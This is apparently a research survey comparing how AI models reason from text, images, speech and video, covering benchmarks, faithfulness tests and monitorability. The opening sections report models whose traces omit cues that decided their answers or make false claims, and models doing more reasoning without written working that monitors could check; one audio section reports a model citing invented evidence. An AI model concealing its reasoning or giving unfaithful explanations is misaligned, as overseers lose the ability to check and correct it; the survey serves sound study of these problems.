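In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a reasoning trace that leaves out something that influenced the answer may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. A model's computation is spread across many internal values, and a short written account has to omit most of it. They tested the argument mainly on three small models, using text-only multiple-choice questions with planted cues. The usual test marked at least 80% of the relevant traces as unfaithful because they didn't mention the cue.

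Other tests showed that these supposedly unfaithful traces had affected the answers. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced the traces with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and as many as 60% in one. A further analysis found that a cue can influence the answer partly through a trace that never mentions it, as the title does in the shop example.

They also asked each question many times and measured how likely it was that at least one trace would mention the cue. If *n* replies follow the cue and *c* of them mention it, the chance of at least one mention among *k* replies drawn from them is:

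faithful@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* replies from *n*. If two of ten replies mention the cue, the chance that at least one of three randomly chosen replies mentions it is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. For a cue presented as a professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 90% for one model with 16 replies. More replies made little difference when the cue was hidden in metadata or in a pattern of black squares.

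The high figure can occur even when most replies don't mention the cue. If only 13% of replies mention it, 16 independent replies will include at least one mention 89% of the time, but someone who reads a single trace will usually see none. The results do support the narrower claim that a missing mention doesn't by itself prove that the rest of the trace is false or had no effect on the answer.

Barez and colleagues require a faithful trace to identify all the factors that were important in causing the answer and correctly describe how they led to it, but not to describe every internal computation. By this definition, a trace is unfaithful if it leaves out a cue that changed the answer. They acknowledge that planted-cue tests can overstate the problem, but argue that any notable amount of unfaithfulness is dangerous when people rely on traces for safety.

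Much of the disagreement is about what the trace is for. A trace that omits the chart's title may still help someone find an arithmetic mistake, but an overseer couldn't learn from it that the title decided the answer. Incompleteness is also a less convincing excuse for some traces on image questions. In one example from *Beyond What They Say*, Qwen2.5-VL correctly called a polygon purple without a cue, then reported that it was red when marks in the image pointed to that answer. The second trace omitted the cue and also made a false statement about the image. A reader who knew nothing about the cue could still catch such a case by checking the trace's steps against the image.

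### Reasoning that models don't write down

A trace can also omit the deciding steps because the model never wrote them. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute report that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of their work, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For models tested earlier, the limit was about 6 minutes. An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that models reason better without a written trace when the base models they are built from are better at predicting text. Neither the abstract of the institute's report nor OpenAI's summary mentions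 tests with images, and the news account describes mathematics problems and simulated computer environments. These findings don't establish whether models leave more of their reasoning unwritten for images than for text. If the share differs, comparing traces alone could make reasoning in one modality look worse only because the model wrote less of it down.

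## Does reasoning hold up for speech and other sounds?

The best recent models do almost as well on many problems read aloud as they do on the same problems in text, where the words contain everything needed for the answer. They do worse when the answer depends on the sound itself, such as a frightened voice or a car passing from left to right. Voice systems often ignore a tone of voice even when they can recognize it.

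### Text problems read aloud

In 2025, the reasoning gap between text and speech looked very large. Lin, Hu and colleagues built a benchmark called VERA from about 22,000 existing text questions (*Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability*, 2025). Language models first removed questions that needed a diagram or contained too many details to remember. They then rewrote the rest for reading aloud, such as by changing "2024" to "twenty twenty-four", and scored each rewrite for quality. A speech synthesizer read out the 2,931 questions that remained. The researchers checked 200 of these by hand and found that they kept their original meaning and logic.

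The table shows accuracy on three of VERA's five subjects and the average over all five.

| System | Question given as | Mathematics | Science | Facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low effort | Text | 74.8% | 42.2% | 48.3% | 51.7% |
| GPT-4o | Text | 10.4% | 21.7% | 37.5% | 16.5% |
| GPT-realtime | Speech | 6.1% | 13.0% | 27.4% | 11.3% |
| LiveAnswer (GPT-5 with a separate narrator) | Speech | 59.1% | 31.7% | 31.0% | 27.0% |

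In the best-known result, GPT-5 scored 74.8% on mathematics from text, while OpenAI's voice model GPT-realtime scored 6.1% from speech. The 69-point gap doesn't measure the effect of speech, because these are different models. GPT-4o, an older model that doesn't reason at length before it answers, solved only about 12 of the 115 mathematics problems from text, compared with 7 for GPT-realtime from speech. The text models also had web search, and GPT-realtime did not.

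Giving GPT-realtime the typed problems would have been a better control. Lin and colleagues decided against this kind of baseline because a voice model is built to reply quickly even when its input is text. That is a reason to run both comparisons, which together would separate the effect of spoken input from that of a fast model. All these systems now have successors, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest.

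### Has the gap closed, or is the test too easy?

Big Bench Audio, a test from the model-comparison company Artificial Analysis, shows how quickly voice models have improved. *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) describes the test's 1,000 questions, which are read by 23 synthetic voices. The questions ask whether an argument is valid, whether a series of steps leads back to the start, how many objects a list contains, and who is telling the truth in a chain of claims. At launch, GPT-4o scored 92% with text questions and answers, while its voice version scored 66% with spoken questions and answers. With text questions and spoken answers, the score was 74%, so much of the loss seemed to come from the spoken output.

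As of December 2026, 16 of the 45 entries on Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* score above 95%, and the highest scores 99.8%. The table compares some of these systems' scores with their results on τ-Voice 2.0, a test of simulated customer-service calls. A system passes a τ-Voice task only if it leaves the company's records in the correct state.

| Voice model and reasoning setting | Big Bench Audio | τ-Voice 2.0 |
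|---|---|---|
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 99.2% | 54.6% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 98.5% | 71.6% |
| Gemini 4 Live, high | 98.3% | 75.0% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, high | 96.6% | 39.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal | 71.8% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high | 96.6% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal | 71.3% | 26.2% |

A model that scores 99% from speech could score at most one point higher from text, so the gap on these questions has closed for the best models. The test has become too easy to show whether a gap remains on harder problems. The questions have been public since 2024, and some models may have trained on them.

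Voice systems still fail at harder tasks on the τ-Voice leaderboard, but it has no text scores for comparison. An earlier version of the test did include them. In *τ-Voice* (2026), GPT-5 completed 85% of tasks in text, while the best voice system completed 51% with clear audio and 38% with noise and varied accents. As in VERA, the gap depends on the text model. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, completed 54% in text, only three points more than the best voice system with clear audio. A second analysis in the paper reports 76% for GPT-4.1 and at most 68% for the voice systems, so the size of the gap between them is uncertain.

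Voice models now also do well on some difficult questions. In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026), Gemini 3.8 scored 87.5% to 90.1% across four spoken versions of GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. GPT-realtime had scored 13.0% on VERA's adaptation of the same benchmark, though the two tests may have presented the questions differently.

The best evidence on whether the gap has closed comes from testing the same model on both recordings and their transcripts. *Benchmarking LLMs on the Massive Sound Embedding Benchmark (MSEB)* (2026) did this for questions whose answer is a span of text. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.588 from recordings and 0.589 from correct transcripts. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scored 0.477 from recordings and 0.561 from transcripts.

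A model can have the same average score on text and speech but get different results on many individual test cases, as happens with images. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) reports how many cases each model got right in both versions, in only one, or in neither.

| Model | Both | Text only | Speech only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Omni | 11,270 | 762 | 674 | 1,330 |
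| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10,920 | 1,169 | 498 | 1,453 |

Qwen3.8 Omni was right 85.7% of the time from text and 85.1% from speech, but the outcome differed between the two in 1,436 cases, or about 10%. Some of these would probably also differ between two runs on the same text. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a larger gap, with 86.1% from text and 81.3% from speech. The cases test how well a model handles a long conversation, so they don't establish whether difficult reasoning holds up equally well in speech.

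### Having to speak while reasoning

Lin and colleagues suggest that voice models reason poorly because they have to start speaking almost at once. A text model can try an approach, find a mistake and start again before answering, but a voice model can't take back what it has already said.

Lin and colleagues offer limited evidence for this. Letting the open model Audio Flamingo 3 think for longer before it spoke changed its average score from 1.7% to 1.5%, but it solved none of the mathematics problems either way, so the test reveals little about whether thinking time helps. LiveAnswer, which used GPT-5 for the reasoning and another model to narrate it, still scored 15.7 points below GPT-5 in mathematics. Lin and colleagues attribute most of that loss to the narrator, which sometimes contradicted GPT-5's reasoning.

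*Reducing the Output-Mode Gap in Speech Language Models* (Tan, Tao and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of speaking by keeping the model and the spoken question the same. One model tested, Step-Audio-2-mini, alternates between text tokens and sound tokens when it speaks, so each new text token depends partly on the sounds already produced. It answered 75.3% of spoken arithmetic questions correctly when it only wrote, but when it also spoke, the text it produced alongside the speech was correct for 32.5%. A second model, Baichuan-Audio, fell from 66.3% to 53.9%.

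Asking for written-out reasoning widened the accuracy gap between text-only replies and replies that also included speech. On 1,000 logic and language questions recorded by people, it raised Step-Audio-2-mini's accuracy from 56.8% to 58.6% when the model only wrote, but lowered it from 48.6% to 39.6% when the model also spoke. One possible reason is that sound tokens counted toward the limit of 4,096 tokens per reply, which may have cut off some long solutions.

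Tan and colleagues then trained the model to choose the words it would have chosen without speaking. On the arithmetic questions, this raised the accuracy of its text from 32.5% to 58.9%, but that of its spoken answers only from 28.7% to 36.2%. A comparison of text and speech inputs should therefore keep the output format the same, preferably text, or it will mix the effect of the input with that of the output.

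Newer voice systems suggest that replying quickly no longer rules out good reasoning. In VERA, no voice system that began its reply within 1.5 seconds scored above about 11%. Gemini 4 Live starts speaking after 0.39 seconds on average and scores 98.3% on Big Bench Audio, though that test is easier and the model's first words may not contain the answer. Another solution is to have a separate model do the reasoning in the background. The voice model in OpenAI's GPT-Live-1 does this in the customer-service test, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*.

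### Losing track of who said what

Models can reason worse when they hear a question than when they read it, even if they reply in text, so having to speak can't explain that gap. In *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) found that the gap was concentrated in one kind of problem. They gave two open models 250 questions on each of four tasks, as text and as synthetic speech. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would get about 50% right. In the "web of lies" task, a model might be told that Ana tells the truth, that Ben says Ana lies and that Cara says Ben lies, then be asked whether Cara tells the truth.

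The researchers also tried prompts with instructions for working through each task. For the web of lies, the instructions were to list the people, write down each person's claim and then resolve the claims in order. Each cell gives accuracy from speech, then from text.

| Task | Qwen2.5-Omni, ordinary prompt | Qwen2.5-Omni, structured prompt | Phi-4-Multimodal, ordinary prompt | Phi-4-Multimodal, structured prompt |
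|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of adjectives | 73.2%, 72.0% | 62.4%, 83.2% | 56.4%, 61.6% | 54.8%, 77.2% |
| Navigation | 58.0%, 52.8% | 80.4%, 80.8% | 59.2%, 58.0% | 66.4%, 82.0% |
| Plausible sports claims | 55.6%, 56.4% | 61.6%, 77.6% | 48.0%, 55.6% | 54.4%, 64.0% |
| Web of lies | 52.8%, 86.8% | 69.2%, 95.6% | 50.8%, 91.6% | 75.2%, 87.2% |

With the ordinary prompt, both models could solve the web of lies from text but did little better than chance when it was spoken. Hsu and colleagues think that the audio encoder, which compresses the recording, blurs the boundaries between words, so the model loses track of which claim belongs to which person. Misheard names alone don't seem to be the cause, because Qwen's accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 86.0% when Hsu and colleagues replaced every name in the text version with a random string. With the structured prompt, Qwen could solve a spoken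 problem even after writing "Cass" for "Ka", because it used the wrong name consistently.

Part of the problem may be that the models wrote too little, as some did with images. Phi-4 wrote full solutions to the text questions, but 97% of its replies to the spoken ones were shorter than 30 characters. This explanation fits Qwen less well, because its accuracy on the spoken web of lies task rose by only 2.4 points when the prompt included a general request to think step by step.

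The table also weakens the conclusion that the gap is limited to one task. On navigation and sports, both models were close to guessing with the ordinary prompt, which left little room for a gap. The structured prompts usually helped more with text than with speech, and new gaps opened on several tasks. Qwen's gap over all four tasks grew from 7.1 to 15.9 points. Only its navigation results were both strong and equal for text and speech. Both models are also small. Newer voice models that score above 95% on Big Bench Audio must have largely overcome the problem, because a quarter of its questions are web-of-lies puzzles.

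### What transcripts reveal about the gap

As with images, transcription can help separate trouble understanding the input from trouble reasoning about it. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-Omni on transcripts made by a speech recognizer and compared its scores with those for the original text and the recordings. They used the same four tasks from the BBH benchmark and a spoken version of MMLU.

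text − speech = (text − transcript) + (transcript − speech)

BBH: 72.7 − 59.9 = (72.7 − 67.4) + (67.4 − 59.9), or 12.8 = 5.3 + 7.5

MMLU: 73.5 − 70.2 = (73.5 − 59.2) + (59.2 − 70.2), or 3.3 = 14.3 − 11.0

On BBH, more than half of the gap remained after accounting for transcription errors. On MMLU, the transcripts lowered performance more than the recordings did. The recognizer got only about 3% of the words wrong in a check of 200 questions, so the drop may come from changes in the layout of the questions and answer options. The researchers warn that the control can't separate the effects of layout changes from those of transcription errors.

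Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o had similar internal vectors for spoken and typed versions of a question in their middle layers. In the last layers, however, the models' preference for the correct answer often differed between the two versions. Qwen2-Audio's vectors for the two versions were never very similar in any layer. The gap between speech and text may therefore have different causes in different models, and making a model's vectors for speech and text similar may not be enough to close it.

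In the late layers, Qwen2.5-Omni also spread its attention over many more tokens for speech than for text. When the researchers concentrated this attention, the model favored one answer more strongly, but not necessarily the right one. Playing the recordings 1.2 times faster, which gives the model fewer sound tokens, corrected its answers to 61 of the 178 BBH questions that it had got right only from text. Overall accuracy rose by 2.2 points, or 22 questions, so at least 39 right answers must have become wrong.

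A poor synthetic voice can create a false gap between speech and text results. *Transcribe, Then Reason* (Li and Shi, 2026) found that models seemed worse at recalling facts from speech than from text when the voice was robotic, but the difference disappeared when the voice was clear and natural-sounding.

Li and Shi also show that a model can gain from transcription without reasoning badly about sound. They asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to write thorough reviews of long recordings and papers. When it reviewed a 42-minute talk directly, it covered 32 of 51 facts, although its own transcript contained the 19 it left out. When it wrote the review from that transcript, it covered 49. Over 21 recordings and papers, this method raised coverage by an average of 11.8 points.

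Transcribing and reviewing in a single reply usually worked less well than doing them in separate replies, and a much larger reasoning budget made almost no difference. Li and Shi conclude that the model needs a separate reply for each job, whatever the modality. The lists of facts came from the same model's transcripts, and this may have favored the two-step method. For long recordings, a fair text comparison would also give the model two replies.

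### When the evidence is in the sound

Some audio questions have no complete text version. *XModBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses content, such as a barking dog, that people can recognize from a sound, a picture or video, or a written description. It contains 10,220 multiple-choice questions, each in six versions, for a total of 61,320. Each version presents something in one modality and the four options in another, so a model might hear a bark and choose among four pictures. Other questions cover direction, the order of events, speech, emotion and music.

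| Question → options | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|
| Image → text | 88.6% | 95.6% |
| Text → image | 79.8% | 91.8% |
| Audio → text | 71.0% | 92.4% |
| Text → audio | 64.4% | 91.1% |
| Image → audio | 60.8% | 86.4% |
| Audio → image | 58.9% | 91.5% |

The first of the benchmark's two measures, modality disparity, shows what happens when one modality replaces another and the rest of the question stays the same. Replacing text with audio gives:

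(image → audio − image → text) + (audio → image − text → image) = (60.8 − 88.6) + (58.9 − 79.8) = −48.7

The 49-point loss is the sum of two differences, so the average loss is about 24 points. Replacing images with audio gives −33, and replacing text with images gives about −15. The same calculation for text and audio gives −9.5 for people, so the audio versions are slightly harder for them too, but far less so than for the model.

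The second measure, directional imbalance, compares a model's scores on a pairing and its reverse. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 8.8 points higher when it matched an image to text options than when it matched text to image options. The paper's text describes this as a drop, but its results show a gain. An imbalance is not surprising, because a model has to recognize four images when the options are images and only one when the options are text.

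Much of the gap probably comes from recognition rather than reasoning. The words "dog barking" already identify the sound, whereas a model given the recording has to work out what it is. Some questions require a further step, such as doubling the number of times a person jumps, but a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model miscounted the jumps or got the doubling wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 50.1% on spatial questions and 60.8% on questions about time, compared with about 89% for people on both.

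Newer models still score lower on questions about sound than on questions about meaning. In *MuLA-Bench* (2026), which uses long recordings, Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 79.1% of questions about meaning correctly but only 55.3% of those about acoustic details. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the scores were 72.1% and 26.6%. Some of the gap may exist because the two sets of questions differ in difficulty.

### Hearing a tone of voice and acting on it

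The same words can call for different actions depending on how someone says them. *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen* (Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou, 2026) tested this with four voice systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In one simulated call, an emergency dispatcher phones back someone who is crying but insists that everything is fine. In another, a bank customer approves an $8,400 transfer in a frightened voice. In the third, a person sarcastically agrees to volunteer. Each system handled each call five times.

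The systems followed the words in 59 of the 60 calls. They ended the call every time the person was crying, approved 19 of the 20 transfers and signed up every sarcastic volunteer. But when the researchers played the opening clips and asked directly about the speaker's tone, three of the four systems usually recognized the distress, fear or sarcasm. A text model that saw only the words never identified the distress or fear, so the systems must have used the sound.

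Instructions helped in only one of the scenarios. When the researchers told the systems not to approve a transfer based on words alone if the customer sounded pressured, the systems referred 15 of the 20 frightened callers to other staff. A similar instruction changed only one of the 20 calls with the crying person, although the systems mentioned the distress more often. Because the study used only three scenarios and synthetic voices, it shows that the failure can occur but doesn't show how common it is.

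A larger test found the same weakness but more variation between systems. Mangla (2026), in *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, wrote 183 scenarios in which the words stay the same but a change in the audio changes the correct action. In one, a customer agrees to have the electricity disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. To find out whether a system used the audio, Mangla compared it with a pipeline that reads only a transcript:

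benefit of hearing = (system's score from audio − its score from text) − (the same difference for the pipeline)

Only 11 of the 23 systems that could take this test had a benefit clearly above zero. The four leading systems all recognized the medical monitor, but three scheduled the disconnection anyway and none placed the required hold on the account. Mangla estimates that perfect hearing would raise these systems' scores by 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale, while perfect decisions about what they already heard would raise them by 0.28. On calls where emotion mattered, these systems did detectably better than the pipeline only when the prompt stated the relevant rule.

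Those estimates depend on whether the cues were audible. No person had rated 247 of the 309 scored clips. An automatic judge had approved them, but in a separate check its judgments matched people's on only a third of the clips. Listeners who judged a sample of recordings chose the intended cue 78% of the time.

Speech models may rely on words partly because many of them effectively transcribe the audio. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, found the transcript's words in the models' internal states and showed that the models needed this information to answer. In most common uses, the models behaved like a speech recognizer connected to a language model, but in heavy noise they did worse than such a system.

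A model's explanation can hide this reliance by making the answer seem based on the voice. Bartelds and colleagues had speakers with five accents read passages about Italy, Japan and the Netherlands, then asked the systems to name the accent and give audible evidence. GPT Realtime 2 mostly named the country in the passage. In one case, it labeled an Australian voice Italian and cited pronunciation features that weren't in the recording.

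## Does reasoning hold up for video?

No test yet shows how much worse models reason from video than from text, because most videos have no equivalent text version. Tests on video alone show that models often miss evidence and many of their right answers come with faulty reasoning steps. Writing out more reasoning helps some models on some questions and hurts others.

### What video adds

Suppose the shop's chart becomes a short animation. The picture shows only the 2025 bar, which grows to 30 after ten seconds and to 50 by the end. A narrator says the shop sold 40 units in 2024. The step "the 2025 bar is at 30" is true at ten seconds and false at the end, so nobody can check it without knowing which moment it describes. A model that takes 30 as the final value will report a 25% fall in sales instead of a 25% rise. A model that receives the picture without the sound can't calculate the change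 at all, because it doesn't have the 2024 figure.

*V-STORM* (Jiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more serious example, in which a model correctly reports that someone entered a restricted area but names the wrong person or time. The benchmark therefore scores the times and places cited in a trace separately from the trace's logic and answer.

### Frames the model never receives

Most models receive a video as a series of still frames. A common setting is 64 evenly spaced frames, which for a ten-minute video means one about every nine seconds. If the bar reaches 50 between two frames and the scene changes before the second, no frame shows the final value. The model's trace will then be wrong even if it reads every frame correctly, so testers should check that the sampled frames contain the evidence.

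Sending more frames doesn't reliably solve the problem. *MMSI-Video-Bench* (2025) has 1,106 questions about space and motion in videos averaging 72 seconds. GPT-4o scored 31.6% with 50 evenly spaced frames and 28.1% with all the frames that the question writers had used. *Video-MME-v2* (2026) uses a 100-point score that rewards models for answering related questions consistently. With subtitles, going from 64 to 512 frames raised the largest Qwen3.5 model's score from 30.6 to 39.1 but lowered the 122-billion-parameter version's score from 26.7 to 25.1.

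Choosing frames that resemble the question can also fail. It lowered three models' scores on *MMSI-Video-Bench* by 0.8 to 3.2 points. One question in the benchmark asks how a dog moves while it is out of sight, which can't be answered from frames that show the dog.

### Perception steps and reasoning steps

*VCR-Bench* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adapts the reference-step method of MME-CoT to video. The benchmark has 1,034 questions about 859 videos. Gemini 2.0 helped draft the reference solutions, and people checked them. Of the 4,078 reference steps, 68% are perception steps, which state what happens in the video, and 32% are reasoning steps, which draw conclusions from it.

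The researchers used GPT-4o as the judge and calculated recall, precision and F1 separately for the two kinds of step. A step counts toward recall only if it has the right time, people and objects. Precision excludes steps the judge can't check against the reference.

Perception was weaker than reasoning, with an average F1 of 33.5% compared with 42.5%. But for four of the 19 models, recall and precision give opposite results.

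| Model | Recall, perception and reasoning | Precision, perception and reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 52.4% and 66.6% | 70.0% and 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 51.4% and 55.3% | 61.0% and 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 46.2% and 47.4% | 60.2% and 46.1% |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 11.1% and 33.1% | 95.7% and 52.0% |

Every model had lower recall for perception than for reasoning, leaving out many necessary observations. All except o1 had higher precision for perception, meaning that the observations they wrote down were more often correct than their conclusions. Short replies, rather than poor perception, may explain some of the missing observations, since weaker models such as LLaVA-Video-7B typically wrote only one or two steps. Precision for perception may also be overstated, because the scoring doesn't penalize a false observation that the reference doesn't cover.

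Two errors can also cancel out, as they did in the shop's chart. When asked how many news anchors appear in a video, Qwen2.5-VL-72B wrongly counted a man in a warehouse and missed a woman who appears in the studio at about 2:10, so it still gave the correct answer, two.

### Newer tests of the steps

The models in *VCR-Bench* date from early 2025 or before. In *VideoVera*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 1,000 questions about routes, positions and the order of events. They calculated the answers and reference steps from existing labels, such as the times of actions in kitchen videos. Models write their steps in a fixed format, so a program can check them without a model judge.

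Gemini answered 47.8% of the questions correctly, but gave both a correct answer and a complete, correct trace for only 19.1%. About 60% of its correct answers therefore came with at least one wrong, missing, extra or misplaced step. This standard is strict, because a single unnecessary step fails a trace. The model also received only 24 frames per video and could write at most 640 tokens. Ma and colleagues note that their check measures whether the steps are correct, not whether they reflect the model's internal reasoning.

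Rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers during training improved traces only slightly more than rewarding answers alone. Qwen3-VL-8B originally got both the trace and the answer right on 9.3% of questions. This rose to 22.2% with rewards for answers alone and 22.9% with rewards for both, a difference of seven questions. Both versions had first trained on 1,600 examples, which may account for some of the shared gain.

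Jiao and colleagues report in *V-STORM* that current models can often find the relevant moments and objects, but their main weakness is combining them over several steps. *VCR-Bench* instead suggests that models mainly fail because they miss what the video shows. The two benchmarks use different questions and scoring, and *V-STORM* includes newer models, so the results don't establish whether perception has improved or *V-STORM* requires more reasoning.

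### Does written reasoning help with video?

In *VCR-Bench*, asking for step-by-step reasoning instead of a direct answer raised the accuracy of three closed models by 0.6 to 6.9 points. It lowered the accuracy of two large open models, InternVL2.5-78B and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, by 4.5 and 4.8 points.

*MMSI-Video-Bench* tested a more detailed prompt that told models to analyze the question, gather evidence from the video and then reason to an answer. The prompt did not consistently improve their scores. The researchers suggest that the models couldn't carry out the difficult steps, rather than that they were forgetting them. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 38.0%, compared with 96.4% for people and 24.1% for guessing.

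Later results are also mixed, sometimes for the same model. In *DataVista* (2026), a test on videos that present data, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-32B scored 62.9% overall and the ordinary version 57.3%. On questions about the narrative, the reasoning version scored lower, at 48.0% compared with 50.5%. *TempCloze* (2026) tests whether models can identify the missing middle of a video. The reasoning version scored 14.5 points higher on timing, but 26.3 points lower on meaning and 37.5 points lower on how events progress. The two versions were trained differently, so the written reasoning may not be the only cause of these differences.

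Subtitles often make reasoning more useful. On *Video-MME-v2*, switching to the reasoning version of Qwen3.5-122B added 5.8 points with subtitles and 3.8 without. Qwen3-VL-8B gained 1.5 points with subtitles and lost 0.6 without. *Video-MME-v2* concludes that models rely too heavily on language when they reason. That doesn't explain the result for KimiVL, which lost 3.3 points both with and without subtitles.

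*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) reports that Video-R1, a model trained to reason about video, took about seven times as long as direct answering and was more accurate on only some benchmarks. According to *VideoAuto-R1* (2026), such models are often at least as accurate when they answer directly as when they reason first.

### How much of the reasoning reaches the output?

In *Do Thought Streams Matter?*, Sharma, Nagaonkar and colleagues (2026) studied the reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Flash and the smaller Flash Lite wrote before describing a video scene. They divided 100 hours of video into scenes and gave the models up to ten frames from each, one per second. The models listed the people, actions, setting and other details. GPT-5 extracted individual facts from the reasoning and the final description, and a program matched the two sets.

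If the reasoning mentions six facts and five appear in the description, thought coverage is 5/6. If the description also has six facts and one of them isn't in the reasoning, output grounding is 5/6. This use of "grounding" differs from the usual one because it compares the description with the reasoning instead of the video.

| Model and reasoning limit | Average reasoning tokens | Thought coverage | Output grounding |
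|---|---|---|---|
| Flash, 128 tokens | 105 | 85.3% | 76.7% |
| Flash Lite, 512 tokens | 366 | 94.0% | 94.8% |
| Flash Lite, 1,024 tokens | 718 | 95.4% | 96.6% |
| Flash, no limit | 1,021 | 95.3% | 96.4% |

Most of the reasoning reached the output in every setting. More reasoning improved the match, but mainly over the first few hundred tokens. The study covered only four settings, split between two models, so it can't show exactly where the improvement levels off.

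With the tightest limit, the reasoning left out nearly a quarter of the facts in the description. Sharma and colleagues call this "compression-step hallucination", though they acknowledge that the model may have considered these facts without writing them down. The difference in length alone could explain much of this, because the descriptions averaged 262 tokens and the reasoning 105.

These results don't show that longer reasoning made the descriptions more accurate, because the reasoning and the description can match perfectly when both are wrong, such as when both call a chef a waiter. Longer reasoning did make the descriptions more specific. Flash labeled the main subject simply "person" in about 15% of scenes with the tightest limit on reasoning and 8% with no limit.

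### Removing the picture or the sound

An image-free score shows whether a model can answer from the question alone. A video with sound needs two more tests, one with only the picture and one with only the sound. In the shop's animation, the picture shows 50 and the narrator says 40, so the model should need both to answer. If the narrator also says that sales reached 50, the model can answer without the picture. If the picture and the sound each give both numbers, the model loses the evidence it needs only when both are removed.

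*OmniReasoning* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,150 questions, each with an evidence chain that links timed clues from the picture and sound to the answer. One question asks for the gap between a mother's birth year and the year engraved in a ring. The model has to hear the mother's age, see the date on a calendar, work out her birth year and compare it with the engraving. These chains could serve as reference steps for grading a model's reasoning, but Lin and colleagues graded only the answers.

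Gemini-3.7-Flash had the best overall score, 57.6%. The table shows how three other models scored on the 750 questions that ask only about events in the video. The last column counts a question as solved if the model got it right from either stream alone.

| Model | Question type | Both streams | Picture only | Sound only | Either alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Multiple choice | 51.7% | 22.4% | 26.1% | 41.9% |
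| Gemini-3.1-Pro | Open-ended | 46.9% | 7.5% | 14.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | Multiple choice | 53.3% | 19.7% | 20.5% | 37.1% |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | Open-ended | 46.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Multiple choice | 42.7% | 14.9% | 22.7% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | Open-ended | 41.9% | 6.9% | 9.9% | 16.3% |

Scores from one stream are low partly because the researchers discarded questions that a model could solve without both. The last column is more informative, because models that merely answered some questions from the picture and others from the sound would not have beaten it when given both streams. The advantage of having both streams is larger for open-ended questions, probably because a model gets two chances to guess a multiple-choice answer in the last column.

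Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus answered 212 questions correctly only when it had both streams. With both, it missed 77 that it had answered correctly from one stream alone, perhaps because the second stream interfered or because the single-stream answer was a lucky guess.

Other benchmarks depend less on combining picture and sound. On WorldSense, Qwen3.5-Plus scored 57.9% from the picture alone, while Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus scored 62.8% with sound as well. These are different models, so the gap can't be attributed to sound alone. *Video-MME-v2* tested Gemini 3 Pro both ways, and its score fell from 49.4 with sound to 38.2 without it.

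### Why a text version is never quite the same

A transcript of the shop's animation can preserve the narrator's words, but not the tone of voice. A written description has to leave out most of what the picture shows, and its writer has to decide what matters. The description "The 2025 bar ends at 50, and sales in 2024 were 40" contains everything needed for the answer, but it also makes the task much easier, because the model no longer has to find the right moment, read the bar or connect it with the narration. For intuitive visual tasks like those in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, describing the important detail might give away the whole answer.

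Lin and colleagues generated their questions from timed descriptions of the picture and sound, then had a model check the answers using only those descriptions. The text is therefore enough to answer those questions, though it isn't equivalent to the videos.

A model may score lower on video than on text even if it reasons equally well about both, because it has to find the evidence in the video and may lose some of it to missing frames. Adding irrelevant events to the text would make the model search there too, though searching a written list would probably still be easier.

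The transcription control is also harder to use with video. A model that describes a video before seeing the question may leave out evidence needed to answer it, but one that has seen the question may do some of the reasoning in its description. Labeled videos like those in *VideoVera* could partly solve this, because researchers could turn the labels into a written list of events. They could then compare the later steps of the model's reasoning from the video and from the list, using only problems where it had correctly identified the necessary events in the video.

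## Which existing benchmarks could a cross-modal test be built on?

None of the twelve benchmarks compared below has everything a cross-modal reasoning test needs. Those with matched versions lack reference steps for grading a reasoning trace, and the hardest new ones have no text versions. A good test would therefore have to borrow from several and generate new problems.

### Six criteria for choosing a benchmark

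These criteria are a proposal, not an established standard.

1. Matched versions: each problem exists in at least two modalities with the same information.
2. Reference steps or a rubric: graders have something to compare a trace with, besides the final answer.
3. Items that need the image or sound: models can't answer them from the wording alone.
4. Checkable answers: a program, or a judge with a short reference answer, can reliably mark them right or wrong.
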